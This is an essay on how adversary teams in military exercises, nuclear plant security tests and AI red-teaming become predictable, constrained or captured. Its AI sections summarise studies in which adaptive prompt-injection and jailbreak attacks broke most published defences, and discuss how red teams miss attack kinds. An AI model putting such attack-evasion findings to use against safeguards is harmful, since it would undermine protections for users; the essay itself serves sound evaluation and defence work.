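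Units are openly coached on how to beat the OPFOR. *The Crucible*, the podcast of the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, devoted an episode to the subject, with the OPFOR's own intelligence officer as the guest. As early as 1981, Warnick and Smith wrote that units going to the National Training Center would have to design their training to counter the OPFOR's tactics. At that time the OPFOR was supposed to fight exactly as the Soviets did, so preparing for one meant preparing for the other. This is no longer true once the OPFOR has habits of its own.

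Much of this preparation is probably useful against any opponent. A brigade that learns to hide its radio signals from Blackhorse has also learned to hide them from Russia. A brigade can also learn only so much about Blackhorse's habits on its rare visits to the Mojave. Blackhorse gets far more practice against American brigades, so the visitors may be the more predictable side there.

### Free play and its limits

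Militaries usually keep the enemy in an exercise from being predictable by letting it make its own decisions. Major Paul Croom, in the Marine Corps Gazette, explains the reasoning in the Marine Corps' doctrine manual. War is a contest between independent wills, each trying to defeat the other, and a "canned" scenario leaves out that essential contest. If the enemy will retreat at noon whatever happens, a commander who attacks at eleven can't learn whether the attack was a good idea.

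Croom thinks that Marine exercises often fall short of this. The OPFOR tends to be small and poorly equipped, and to follow a script in which the visiting unit wins even when it performs badly. According to another article in the Marine Corps Gazette (2020), commanders sometimes assign victory at random. The Marine Corps Association's *Free Play Training* argues that competition changes how people think, because each Marine has to outthink an opponent who is trying to outthink him.

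Free play removes the organisers' script, but a team can still become predictable through habit. Blackhorse already chooses how it fights. If it meets similar brigades over the same passes month after month, it will choose the moves that have worked before, and after enough battles those choices may be as easy to forecast as a script.

Croom's best example is the squads of men that leading women's college basketball teams in the United States practise against. The men are generally faster and stronger than the women's real opponents. Before each game they study film of the next opponent and copy its strategy and individual players, but they make their own decisions on court. The squads are harder to beat than the real opponent, and they also resemble it because they get new film before every game. Even years of completely free play would not give an OPFOR a comparable source of information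 about the adversary it represents.

### Fixed attacks on AI systems

In AI testing, the closest thing to a canned scenario is a fixed attack set, a stored list of attacks, most of which worked against some earlier model. Some are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. Others are prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in documents or web pages to make a model act against its user's interests. Fixed sets take few resources to run and let researchers test every defence against the same attacks.

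The drawback is that the attacks don't change in response to the defence, and the developers building it can study the full list of attacks, whereas a brigade preparing for Blackhorse has to rely on podcasts and experienced soldiers. The developers can train the model on similar examples, or build a filter that recognises them, and keep adjusting until the attack success rate is close to zero.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences included extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, filters, and checks meant to be secret from attackers. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Automated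 attackers tried an attack and used the system's response to improve the next one. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break some of the defences.

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that gave the model extra instructions had let through as few as 1 per cent of the attacks in a fixed set, but they let through more than 95 per cent of the adaptive attacks. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. The most resistant filter still failed 71 per cent of the time. Against one defence with a hidden check, an automated attacker succeeded 76 per cent of the time without details of how the defence worked, and 95 per cent of the time with those details.

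The researchers allowed the attacker a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it would be, so these figures do not predict what criminals will achieve. Nor do the percentages rank the defences, because different defences were given different tests. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still stop careless or unskilled attackers. But the experiment does establish that when a defence succeeds against a fixed list of attacks, developers learn almost nothing about how it would fare against an attacker who can respond to it.

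On a selected group of tests, the human competitors together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. This may be mainly because hundreds of people bring more ideas than a single search program, so the result does not show that a typical person is the better attacker.

### What the 2026 tests added

Later work has mostly confirmed the gap. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences against prompt injection, found that defences which worked on one set of tests often failed on others. Against nearly every defence, an attack that revised itself in response did much better than fixed attacks.

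*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defences that let through few fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive ones. Some of the difference must come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered only 40, which the researchers had picked as vulnerable.

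*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test from April 2026 in which an automated attacker tried to make models reveal secrets, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held was a check in ordinary software outside the model, which inspected each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

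That is encouraging, but the task was unusually easy to check because the software could look for secrets the developers already knew. There is no comparable list of things to search for when the failure is dangerous advice or a harmful action that looks like routine work. All 15,000 attempts also came from the same attacker, so they are weaker evidence about other attackers than the number suggests.

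Some developers have become more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026), which in October introduced a new way of training agents to resist prompt injection, claims robustness only against fixed attacks. Its developers also tried an adaptive attacker, but it could not improve because it never received a signal about which attempts were more promising. They were right not to count this as a success for the defence, because an adaptive attacker that can't improve hasn't really tested it.

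### Automated attackers also form habits

Adaptive attackers are a large improvement on fixed lists, but they can become predictable too, for much the same reason as an army unit. They are often trained by reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks and receives a score for each. Training then makes the model produce more attacks like those that scored well. If one pattern works half the time and another a tenth of the time, an attacker that earns points only for successes will do best by dropping the weaker pattern. When the developers block the stronger one, the success rate falls sharply and the product looks safe, although the weaker pattern would still work if the attacker tried it.

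There is a hint of this in Nasr and colleagues' results. Against defences that relied on training, their reinforcement-learning attacker used the same basic deception in most of its attempts. The deception succeeded, and one method that worked was enough for their purpose. But a laboratory that wants to find *every* serious weakness needs an attacker that keeps looking after it has succeeded.

These habits can also limit the defence. The work on reasoning-enabled task alignment found that training a model against generated attacks left it brittle when those attacks covered too few strategies. A developer who trains and tests a model against the same attacker may therefore get a very good score but little protection against other attacks.

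Testers can require new attacks, but this sometimes lowers the success rate. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new prompt injections for each test, requires every attack to differ from the examples it started with. The new attacks brought success rates back up to levels that matter against most defences that had stopped the fixed attack. But they did worse than the fixed attack against some weak defences, partly because the rule prevented AutoDojo from reusing an old attack that still worked. A team whose managers judge it only by its success rate would be tempted to drop the rule.

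### Estimating what the team has missed

A team can use its own results to estimate how often it will find something new. It sorts its successful attacks into kinds and counts the kinds it has seen only once. That count divided by the total number of successes is an estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind. This method, called Good–Turing estimation, comes from Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good, and ecologists use it to judge how many species a survey has missed.

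In an invented example, a red team has 200 successful attacks against a model, and 10 of them are of kinds that appear only once. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new kind is 10/200, or 5 per cent. This is because, if each attack is set aside in turn, the other 199 include one of the same kind for all but the 10 one-offs. Each of those 10 would have been new to a team that had seen only the rest, and the next success should have roughly the same chance of being new.

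A manager who reads 5 per cent as meaning that the team has found nearly everything could be wrong. Suppose a new team with a different background attacks the same model and also collects 200 successes, of which 60, or 30 per cent, are of kinds not on the original team's list. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference, since with samples of this size each figure would normally be off by only a few percentage points.

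Both figures can be correct because they measure different things. If *p* is the chance that the original team's next success will be of a particular kind, the share of *n* successes that are one-offs will on average equal the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) over all kinds. Each term is the chance that a success is of that kind and that none of the other *n* − 1 successes were. A kind of attack that the team never tries has a *p* of zero, so it adds nothing to the sum, however well it would work. The 5 per cent therefore measures only what the same team, working in the same way, would find next.

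If the team gave up its occasional experiments and used only its favourite attacks, the one-offs would disappear and the estimate would fall towards zero, although the model would be no safer. The formula also assumes that each success is an independent draw, but an automated attacker that builds every attempt on the last one will produce long runs of near copies.

The 30 per cent figure also has limits. It is the share of the fresh team's successful attacks that were new, so all sixty new ones could be of a single kind that the original team had overlooked. The figure depends on how finely the teams sort their attacks, since broader categories leave fewer attacks that appear only once and fewer that count as new. The fresh team also has habits of its own, so a third team might find attacks that are on neither list.

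## How exercise rules decided Millennium Challenge 2002

Even an inventive adversary team can test only what exercise control lets it try. In July and August 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise in which the referees' decisions mattered more in the end than the enemy commander's. The commander, retired Marine lieutenant general Paul Van Riper, wrote a report on what the referees had stopped him from doing and why. According to the National Security Archive (2024), one of its researchers requested the report in 2013, and the Pentagon took eleven years to release part of it.

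### The promise of free play

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, ran the exercise because Congress ordered it. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and faster planning would let American forces win wars in weeks instead of months. One supporting idea was operational net assessment, the study of the enemy's army, economy and politics as a connected system to predict how the enemy would react. Another was effects-based operations, which combined force with diplomatic, financial and other pressure.

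The simulated war was set in 2007. Blue, the American side, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red had 90 under Van Riper, who played a rogue general in a Persian Gulf country. The exercise involved 13,500 people at nine sites with live troops and 17 simulation sites. The command linked 42 simulation programs to track the fighting.

Van Riper had reason to be wary after Joint Forces Command's exercise the year before. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), which draws on interviews with most of the senior officers, the referees in that exercise told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue had never found them. The command then told Congress that the exercise had supported its ideas. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next exercise would be honest free play. General William Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters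 much the same on 18 July 2002: "The OPFOR has the ability to win here."

### The attack on the fleet

Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, first describes limits placed on Red before the first day. In the scenario, Blue's ships and advance units had seventeen days to move into the Gulf. Van Riper wanted to slow them with mines and with missiles fired from unidentified merchant ships, but exercise control refused because Blue could not revise its orders during that period. The fleet therefore began the exercise unharmed inside the Gulf, within range of Red's missiles.

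Blue then gave Red until 27 July to accept eight conditions, the last of which, according to Zenko, was surrender. Van Riper tried twice to open talks and failed. After a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait early on 27 July, he struck first. Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, and it sent out speedboats loaded with explosives. Van Riper told Zenko that the attack was over in five or ten minutes. His own report lists small boats among the weapons that had minimal effect, although popular accounts emphasize the speedboats.

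The sources differ on how many ships Red sank. Zenko gives 19, including the carrier and five amphibious ships. Just Security gives 16, as the Guardian did in 2002. Exercise control allowed only four, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship.

Van Riper's report explains most of the gap. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience assessed the hits to judge which ships were destroyed and which were only out of action. The totals of 16 and 19 may differ over which of the ships that were afloat but unable to fight should count as lost. Control instead started from the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to carry on, and several ships that the officer had ruled out of action returned to play as fully operational.

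The higher totals also depended on the conditions of the exercise, so they don't predict what a real enemy would achieve. At a Pentagon briefing in September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan explained that the live ships had to keep to narrow lanes near the American coast. The simulation copied their positions, so the simulated fleet sat within sight of Red's shore instead of over the horizon. The ships' automatic defences had also started shooting at simulated airliners and merchant ships, and the operators had switched them off.

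Another fault left some of Blue's missiles unable to shoot down missiles fired from aircraft. The naval officer tested how much this mattered by removing every hit from an air-launched missile, which took only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, off his list. Neither Van Riper nor Kernan describes a similar check for the fleet's position or missing defences, which probably mattered more.

Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, could see both sides' plans. He told reporters that Blue's staff had no idea the strike was coming, although Bell had sensed it. He also said that operational net assessment was supposed to have warned them. This finding does not depend on the number of ships. Blue's intelligence summary of 15 July had noted that Red seemed to be practising how to make missiles launched from ships and aircraft arrive together.

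### What Red was not allowed to do

Red could not begin a significant attack between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. because, control said, Blue lacked the staff to run its simulated units around the clock. Zenko describes the rule as binding both sides equally, but control rewrote it on 28 and 29 July. The last version for land forces barred Red from starting a fight but allowed Blue to. Van Riper advised against drawing any conclusions from what happened at night.

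Control also refused two attacks that Red proposed to disrupt the flow of Blue's forces into the region. Red wanted terrorists to shoot down a chartered airliner on 27 July and a tanker aircraft on 28 July. Control explained the first refusal by saying that the computer processing Blue's deployment was short of memory because of real operations and could not stop to make changes. That may well have been true, but it meant that Blue's planners never had to deal with the delays such an attack would have caused.

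Officials gave three different reasons for refusing to let Van Riper use chemical weapons. On 29 July he announced that he would use sarin, a nerve agent, if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director said that this did not fit the persona of the general he was playing, although Van Riper maintained that the command's own description of the persona included a willingness to do so. On 1 August control refused again, this time because Blue's response would involve information too highly classified for the exercise. General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing 20/8* (2002) that the troops were real soldiers on the ground and that an imaginary gas attack would have interrupted expensive live training.

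It matters which of these was the real reason. If Red's general would never have used sarin, the landing was a fair test even though Blue didn't face it. If he would have used it but was stopped because the troops had a schedule to keep, the exercise provided no evidence about landing against an enemy who uses it.

### The orders that went round Van Riper

Also on 29 July, the exercise director, Brigadier General Jim Smith, began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, George Utter. Utter worked full-time for Joint Forces Command, where Smith was his boss, according to the Army Times report reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Van Riper found Utter giving the staff instructions that contradicted Van Riper's own.

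Smith's reason was that Blue had "not set conditions" for the landing that live troops were waiting to carry out. In messages that Van Riper copied into his report, Control told Red's operators which air-defence radars to switch on so that Blue could find and bomb them. If that did not clear a path for the aircraft, the operators were to switch off the remaining radars.

After that, control scripted more and more of the war. On 5 August it had Red surrender two of four disputed islands because Blue could not gather enough force to attack them all. Blue also could not find Red's general, so from that day control set his location every day until a planned raid killed him on the 9th.

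Control's help also made one of the new ideas look better than it was. On 1 August Bell praised a plan for a small raid on a terrorist group as a success for operational net assessment. Van Riper reported that the information behind the plan had come from control's staff, who later worked backwards to connect it to the assessment's database. In September Cash described what sounds like the same plan to reporters as an example of the idea working.

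Van Riper gave up command six days into the exercise but stayed on as an adviser, which is why newspapers reported that he had quit while Pace insisted he had not resigned. Captain John Carman, the command's spokesman, said there was no record of a resignation, according to Life During Wartime's *Ex-General Says Wargames Were Rigged* (2002).

### The organisers' case

Kernan had chosen Van Riper himself, knowing that he was controversial. He answered the criticism by explaining that he had transport aircraft for only 36 hours and could not extend that. In a real war, Blue would have waited for the chemicals to disperse after an attack or landed somewhere else, but the exercise had neither the time nor the training areas. Van Riper knew roughly when the landing had to happen and could plan around it, which no real enemy could have done so reliably. Kernan said he regretted using the words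 "free play". His deputy, Vice Admiral Martin Mayer, denied that anyone had "cooked" the books.

Some of Red's moves may also have been unrealistic. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that a surprise attack by small boats would need a great deal of coordination, and that if the boats hit only one ship at first, the others might defend themselves. Anonymous commenters on the Fabius Maximus blog alleged that Van Riper invented missile boats and put them wherever he liked, but no documents appeared when the blog's author asked for them. According to Van Riper's report, however, exercise controllers demanded detailed evidence for every weapon Red wanted, while Blue received weapons that the Pentagon did not expect to have by 2007.

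Senior officials said in public that the exercise had validated the command's concepts, but by September Kernan was recommending only two of the four main ones. He said effects-based operations needed more work and the tools for operational net assessment did not yet exist.

The charge that the exercise was scripted is no longer seriously disputed. In a passage that Zenko quotes, U.S. Joint Forces Command conceded that it had restricted Red "to the point where the end state was scripted", which ensured a Blue victory. It also acknowledged that the changing rules had caused confusion and might have helped Blue. Yet its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the event as the most realistic assessment of the command's concepts to date.

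### Demonstration, training exercise or experiment

Much of the quarrel was about what kind of event this was, since different purposes justify different rules. The official directive said the event's purpose was to "demonstrate and assess" rapid decisive operations. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002) observed that the Pentagon called it a wargame, an exercise and an experiment, often in the same paragraph.

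A demonstration shows that something can be done. The organisers may arrange the conditions and script the enemy, provided they say so. During Millennium Challenge, Bell planned the landing from a transport aircraft in flight while in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders, and he lost contact for only about 15 minutes. That was a useful demonstration of the communications equipment, despite the script for Red's radars.

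A training exercise gives people practice, so referees may bring "dead" soldiers back to life. Pace was right that a private "killed" on the first day should not spend the next thirteen days sitting in the desert. Referees may also steer the enemy towards a unit so that the unit practises the right task. But they should not let the unit believe it survived through skill.

An experiment has to be able to produce a result that counts against the idea it tests. Organisers can set fixed limits on time or territory if they announce them beforehand and allow for them in the conclusions. They can also start again if they keep the first result on the record. Control could have recorded that Blue lost its fleet, listed the faults in the simulation, and begun a second run with the ships restored. Instead, it replaced the result with the one it needed by ruling that only four ships had sunk.

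The orders of 29 July are harder to defend. The experiment could have tested whether Blue could weaken Red enough to land. Smith's explanation that Blue had not yet done so described a result, but he used it as the reason to move Red out of the way.

Millennium Challenge was a weak experiment even without the scripting. Pace described experimentation as changing one thing at a time to see what happens, but this event covered 11 major concepts, 27 joint initiatives and 46 initiatives from the services. Even if Blue had won fairly, nobody could have said which of them had caused the win. Slate quoted a retired colonel who liked the new ideas but similarly objected to the suggestion that the exercise had validated them.

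Van Riper concluded that the event could be presented only as training that might have improved some procedures. That judgment seems too harsh for the first few days, when Blue's staff failed to foresee a real opponent's attack, but it is fair for the landing and most of what followed.

### How an adjusted enemy can have an equal chance

The US Army's rules for its training centres seem to conflict. Army Regulation 350-50, *Combat Training Center Program* (2018), requires a freethinking opposing force (OPFOR) "with an equal chance to win" and scenarios whose outcome is not assured. It also lets the centres adjust the OPFOR's capabilities to suit the visiting unit's training objectives.

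An exercise can adjust the strength of the opposing force (OPFOR) and still leave the result open if it makes the adjustment before the fight. A chess player who starts without a queen against a beginner changes the odds, but both still play to win and neither knows the result. A training centre can similarly give the OPFOR fewer guns or more drones, tell both commanders the rules, and leave them to fight. The adjustment may even make the contest close. When the National Training Center gave its Soviet-style regiment low priority for artillery, it weakened the regiment without deciding any battle.

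The promises conflict when control changes the enemy during the fight because of who is winning. They also conflict if the first adjustment is so large that one side cannot win. "Equal" can hardly mean that each side wins half the time, given Blackhorse's record, so the practical meaning is that the rules must leave both results possible. The regulation adds that the consequences of decisions should "fully develop" to show cause and effect. (It governs Army training and came 16 years later, so Kernan did not break it.)

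### The same limits in AI tests

AI red teams also work within rules that someone else sets. They may get only two weeks to test before a product's release, be limited to a certain number of attempts, be barred from using some automated tools, or have access only to a copy of the product with dummy files and no real payments. Many of these limits are sensible, since testers should not break into another company's systems or read real customers' messages.

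Each limit still affects what the result means, and can make the developer's system look more or less secure than it is. Suppose a developer's abuse filter keeps suspending the testers' accounts, so the developer exempts them. The test then resembles the exercise with the fleet's defences switched off, and the attack success rate will overstate what an ordinary customer could do. If the developer leaves the filter on but allows each tester only one account, the rate will understate what a criminal with fifty accounts could do.

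The power to rule a finding out of scope needs the most care, because the person using it may already know the result. In a hypothetical example, a red team makes 200 attempts to misuse an AI agent and succeeds 12 times, a rate of 6 per cent. Nine successes come through a partner company's software. The developer rules that software out of scope and reports a rate of 3/200, or 1.5 per cent.

That figure is wrong even if the ruling is reasonable. If 80 of the attempts went through the partner's software, the developer should remove them from the total as well. The success rate is then 3/120, or 2.5 per cent, within scope and 9/80, or about 11 per cent, through the partner's software. A developer who wrote the scope down before the test and publishes both rates has hidden nothing, but one who sets the scope after seeing the twelve successes and publishes only the lowest figure has done much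 the same as control did with the ships.

AI developers have less excuse for this than Kernan had, because they can usually reset the system and repeat the test. If a flaw turns up on the second day, the developer can fix it, let the team continue, and report the results for both versions.

### What makes the constraint log useful

Through most of his 21 pages, Van Riper describes each constraint, usually gives control's reason for it, and judges how much it affects the conclusions, from minor to very significant. The judgements are his own, and he was a known sceptic of the concepts. But he kept them separate from the facts, so a reader can accept that control refused the airliner attack and still disagree about how much the refusal mattered.

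The log also separates minor problems from serious ones, which a general complaint that the exercise was rigged would not do. Van Riper rated the biased coverage by the exercise's fictional news network a minor problem, and the orders that replaced his own a very significant one.

Van Riper's most useful entries connect a constraint to a particular claim. Blue fired 117 interceptors of types that could supposedly shoot down ballistic missiles, but even on a generous assumption, only 50 suitable ones would have existed by 2007. Van Riper therefore warned readers not to draw conclusions from the success of Blue's missile defence, a warning that applies only to that finding.

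An AI red team could easily keep the same kind of log, provided it writes each entry when the limit is imposed and notes who imposed it and whether any results were already known. An entry might record that testers attacked only during office hours, at the developer's request, because the staff who respond to alarms do not work nights. If those staff shut down the attackers' accounts within twenty minutes, readers would know from the entry that this response time applies only to daytime attacks.

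## How adversary teams come to serve the side they test

Van Riper could log what the exercise's controllers had done to him because their orders came from outside his team. An adversary team can also lose its independence without receiving any orders, a process called capture. Its members may depend on the side they test for money, information, future jobs or permission to publish, and in time they may stop looking for things that side would rather not know. Capture is harder to see than a scripted exercise because a captured team may still work hard and believe its own results.

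### Too close or too distant

In 2003 the Defense Science Board listed the usual causes of failure in all kinds of red teams. Some teams do not take the job seriously, and board members recalled rarely receiving a clear objective when they had served on red teams. The bureaucracy captures some teams, while others give up their independence by trying to work out what their sponsor really wants. A team can be so far removed from decisions that nobody has to respond to it, or have so little contact with the blue side that managers treat it as just another outside critic. It can also lose the trust of the people in charge by leaking its findings. Teams that play an enemy can also fall into mirror-imaging or lack the talent or money to seriously challenge the blue side.

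Managing these risks mostly means trading independence against interaction. To find serious weaknesses, a team needs technical details, time with the engineers and somebody who will act on what it finds. The blue side controls much of this, so a team that needs its goodwill has a reason to be gentle. A team that keeps its distance lacks that reason but may spend months attacking a design the engineers have already changed, and managers can then dismiss all its work as uninformed.

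The board thought an organisation's culture might matter most, since red teams do best where people value internal criticism. It also called for "top cover", meaning a senior supporter who protects the team and makes sure someone seriously considers its findings, even if they don't accept them. Top cover makes the trade-off less severe, because a team can depend on the blue side for information without depending on it for its budget or its members' careers.

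### Submarines and missile defence

The Navy's submarine security programme separated the two kinds of dependence. Its analysts had access to details of the submarines they were examining for weaknesses, which the Defense Science Board considered vital. But they had steady funding and answered to an official outside submarine management who could order corrections. They also worked closely with the intelligence agencies without being subordinate to them.

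The people running the Navy's anti-submarine programmes also wanted the team's results, because anything that made an American submarine easier to find might help the Navy find Soviet ones. That probably made the team harder to ignore, since part of the Navy had a use for its findings even when another part didn't welcome them.

The missile defence agencies tried several kinds of red team over almost two decades, with less success. One kind had little contact with the blue side and described countermeasures an enemy might build. These descriptions generally became "evaluate-to" threats, which engineers use to assess a design, and had little effect on the programme. The "design-to" threats, which engineers must build the system to defeat, came from intelligence reports and had much more effect.

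Another kind of missile defence team looked for weaknesses in the American system itself, which required constantly exchanging details with the system's designers. The board had the impression that this exchange had been hard to achieve and sustain, despite good intentions. The agency's director was trying to improve it by having the red team work on a few critical issues and using a prominent group of referees to get the two sides talking.

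It was sometimes right to keep a team away from the designers of the system it studied. One team, made up entirely of British citizens, studied the American system through unclassified US material and foreign sources and had no direct contact with its designers. The team's purpose was to learn what an outsider could find out, and briefings from the engineers would have defeated it.

Rumsfeld's 1998 commission, which Congress had created, influenced the managers more than any other outside effort. The board thought the commission had made later red team work more acceptable by freeing it from intelligence estimates that mostly extended what analysts had already seen. But the commission had also warned that a missile threat could arrive sooner than the intelligence agencies expected, a warning that people building missile defences had reason to welcome. Influence is therefore poor evidence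 of independence, since an organisation may listen most readily to critics who support its case for more money.

The contrast between the two programmes is suggestive, but it is not a controlled comparison. The submarine programme also had highly competent staff and a purpose that nobody in the Navy disputed, so its reporting line may not fully explain its success.

### How an industry helped to define its attacker

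The best-documented public case of pressure on an adversary team comes from American nuclear power plants. Private guards protect the plants, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests the guards with mock attacks. The attackers work from the "design basis threat", a partly secret description of the attack that a plant must be able to resist. It sets the number of attackers, their weapons and equipment, the size of a vehicle bomb and the help they might get from an employee. In this report's terms, it is a threat model with legal force, and each addition can cost the plants' owners millions of dollars.

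The NRC revised this threat in April 2003, in response to the attacks of September 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes the revision. The NRC's threat assessment staff studied intelligence on terrorist attacks around the world and sent a draft to the industry, other agencies and state governments in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons and to the assumption that a violent employee might join the attack. It estimated that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards.

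The staff then reduced the bomb to the size NEI had proposed and removed some of the weapons. But they kept the violent employee and one disputed weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s. The five-member commission that heads the NRC then removed that weapon and one other. It also let plants reduce the assumed risk from employees through background checks, drug tests and similar measures.

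GAO called the process generally logical and well defined, and the commission accepted the number of attackers the staff had recommended. But GAO also found that the staff had made changes the industry wanted although the intelligence had not changed. It concluded that this created the appearance of industry influence over the threat assessment, but did not claim that the industry had captured the process. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what it was reasonable to require, not from the industry's objections. They had consulted the industry during the analysis instead of afterwards in order to finish sooner.

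The industry may have been right about some of the changes. Terrorists had rarely used vehicle bombs as large as the one in the draft. But the staff also justified the change by saying that a bomb of that size would not be reasonable or practical to include. Practicality depends on how much land a plant has for barriers and what its owner can afford, rather than on what terrorists might do. Because the same people had judged both the threat and the practicality of defending against it in one document, nobody could tell how far the cost of defence had changed their view of the enemy.

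The commissioners were entitled to consider cost. They also had to decide where a private guard force's duty ended and the government's began, because a rule exempts plants from defending themselves against an "enemy of the United States". NRC officials said the rule's original purpose, in 1967, was to cover a possible Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. GAO complained that the commissioners had never agreed on criteria for drawing this line and had given different reasons for their votes.

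GAO therefore recommended that a separate office handle the industry's comments, and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) accepted the separation and said it had already moved the work to other branches. It rejected the criteria because they could unduly restrict the commissioners' legal discretion. In its earlier comments on GAO's draft, it had also rejected "any implication of arbitrariness".

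The effect on the mock attackers is the same whatever the motive. They may use only what the design basis threat allows, so even a brilliant and completely honest team cannot show what would happen if real attackers brought a weapon that the commissioners had removed. (The NRC later approved tests that go beyond the official threat, but only for plants that volunteer after clearly defeating the first two mock attacks.)

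AI developers can make the same mistake. Suppose a red team assumes that a fraudster will control fifty accounts, and the product team replies that stopping that fraudster would make it too hard for honest customers to sign up. The company may reasonably decide to accept the risk. But if the red team instead assumes a fraudster with a single account, the risk disappears from the results and nobody has to decide whether to accept it.

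### The guard company that supplied the attackers

Before 2001, nuclear plants used their own guards, guards from other plants, or police officers as mock attackers. Trial exercises after the September 2001 attacks showed that these teams did not always attack as well as a trained enemy would. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, is the main account of what happened next.

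In December 2003 the NRC's staff gave the commissioners five options, and the commissioners chose to let the industry select and train a single pool of attackers to NRC standards. The industry had wanted individual plants to keep their own teams because it worried that a permanent force would eventually become so skilled that it exceeded the official threat, a complaint critics might also make about Blackhorse.

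The staff's paper left out the Department of Energy's June 2003 offer to supply attackers for the tests. The inspector general concluded that the offer was workable and that the commissioners should have seen it among the options.

In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute gave the contract for mock attackers to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a "blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut's attackers could make its own guards look good by attacking half-heartedly, and a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official wondered whether they might also attack competitors' sites more aggressively. The Energy Department had offered to provide attackers, and would probably have hired them from a Wackenhut subsidiary, but that subsidiary did not guard any nuclear power plants.

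NEI responded with three commitments. The manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, not to the head of its nuclear guard business. The company would recruit attackers from all nuclear sites, including those its competitors guarded. Nobody would attack their own home site. About a third of the attackers came from other companies. But the commitments were voluntary, the NRC had no authority to enforce them, and NEI's security director admitted that he had to take the chief executive's word about the reporting line. Even with that reporting line, the attackers' manager and the head of the guard business worked for the same chief executive, whose company earned money from guarding plants.

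The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defended the choice partly by arguing that Wackenhut's knowledge of nuclear plants would make its people better attackers. The commission's inspectors chose the targets, approved the attack plans, watched the exercise and decided the result, while its contractors followed the attackers around the site. Wackenhut's officials argued that any other security company would have faced the same suspicion, because it would also have had plants to guard. One commissioner added that the old arrangement, in which a plant's own guards might play the attackers, had been worse.

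These are substantial answers. The inspector general's staff watched exercises at three plants and saw no sign that anyone had leaked the plans or fixed the result. GAO also saw the tests expose serious weaknesses. At one site, some attackers entered the protected area in all three mock attacks and reached their targets in two, although faulty laser equipment and other problems left the outcome of those two in doubt. The NRC ordered a second inspection, and the owner said it had spent another $37 million on security before that inspection.

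The safeguards were better at catching leaks than a lack of effort. Inspectors knew how long each guard should take to reach a new position, so guards who moved too early would stand out. An attacker who chose a slightly worse route, or waited a little too long, would look much like one who had made an honest mistake.

There are too few plants for the overall results to prove that attackers were not trying hard enough. POGO counted Wackenhut guards at 30 of 64 plants. Suppose attackers visited all 64 once and succeeded at 2 of Wackenhut's 30 and 8 of the other 34. The success rates would be about 7 per cent and 24 per cent. If the guard company made no difference, chance alone would still put two or fewer of the ten successes at Wackenhut's plants about 6 per cent of the time. The NRC visited each site only once every three years, so even a gap this large would take a full cycle to appear,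 and it would be grounds for suspicion but not proof. It could also mean that Wackenhut's guards were better. Outsiders could not make the comparison because the results were secret.

Leaks were a more practical concern. The NRC gave NEI a six-month schedule of tests, although NEI's only use for it was to pass it on to Wackenhut. The NRC Office of the Inspector General heard that a plant owner's employee, on loan to NEI, may have told the owner when its next test would be. In March 2006 the Wackenhut executive who ran the attackers and was responsible for keeping them separate from the guards moved to an operations job elsewhere in the company. At another exercise, GAO saw a plant employee on a safety tour make gestures that could have shown the guards which targets to expect.

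The arrangement later became firmer. Wackenhut, part of the G4S group, took the G4S name in 2010 and continued to manage the attackers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says, in a description of the programme under the new name, that it *requires* a clear separation between attackers and guards. Serving members of US special operations forces also evaluate the attackers' performance, according to the commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. These evaluators can judge whether an attack was half-hearted, and they are not responsible for guarding any plants.

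### Advance knowledge at Y-12

Defenders can also spoil a test without help from the attackers. The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. In June 2003 its guards, who worked for Wackenhut's government services subsidiary, faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would lose two of them decisively. They won all four, which made the government's site manager suspicious.

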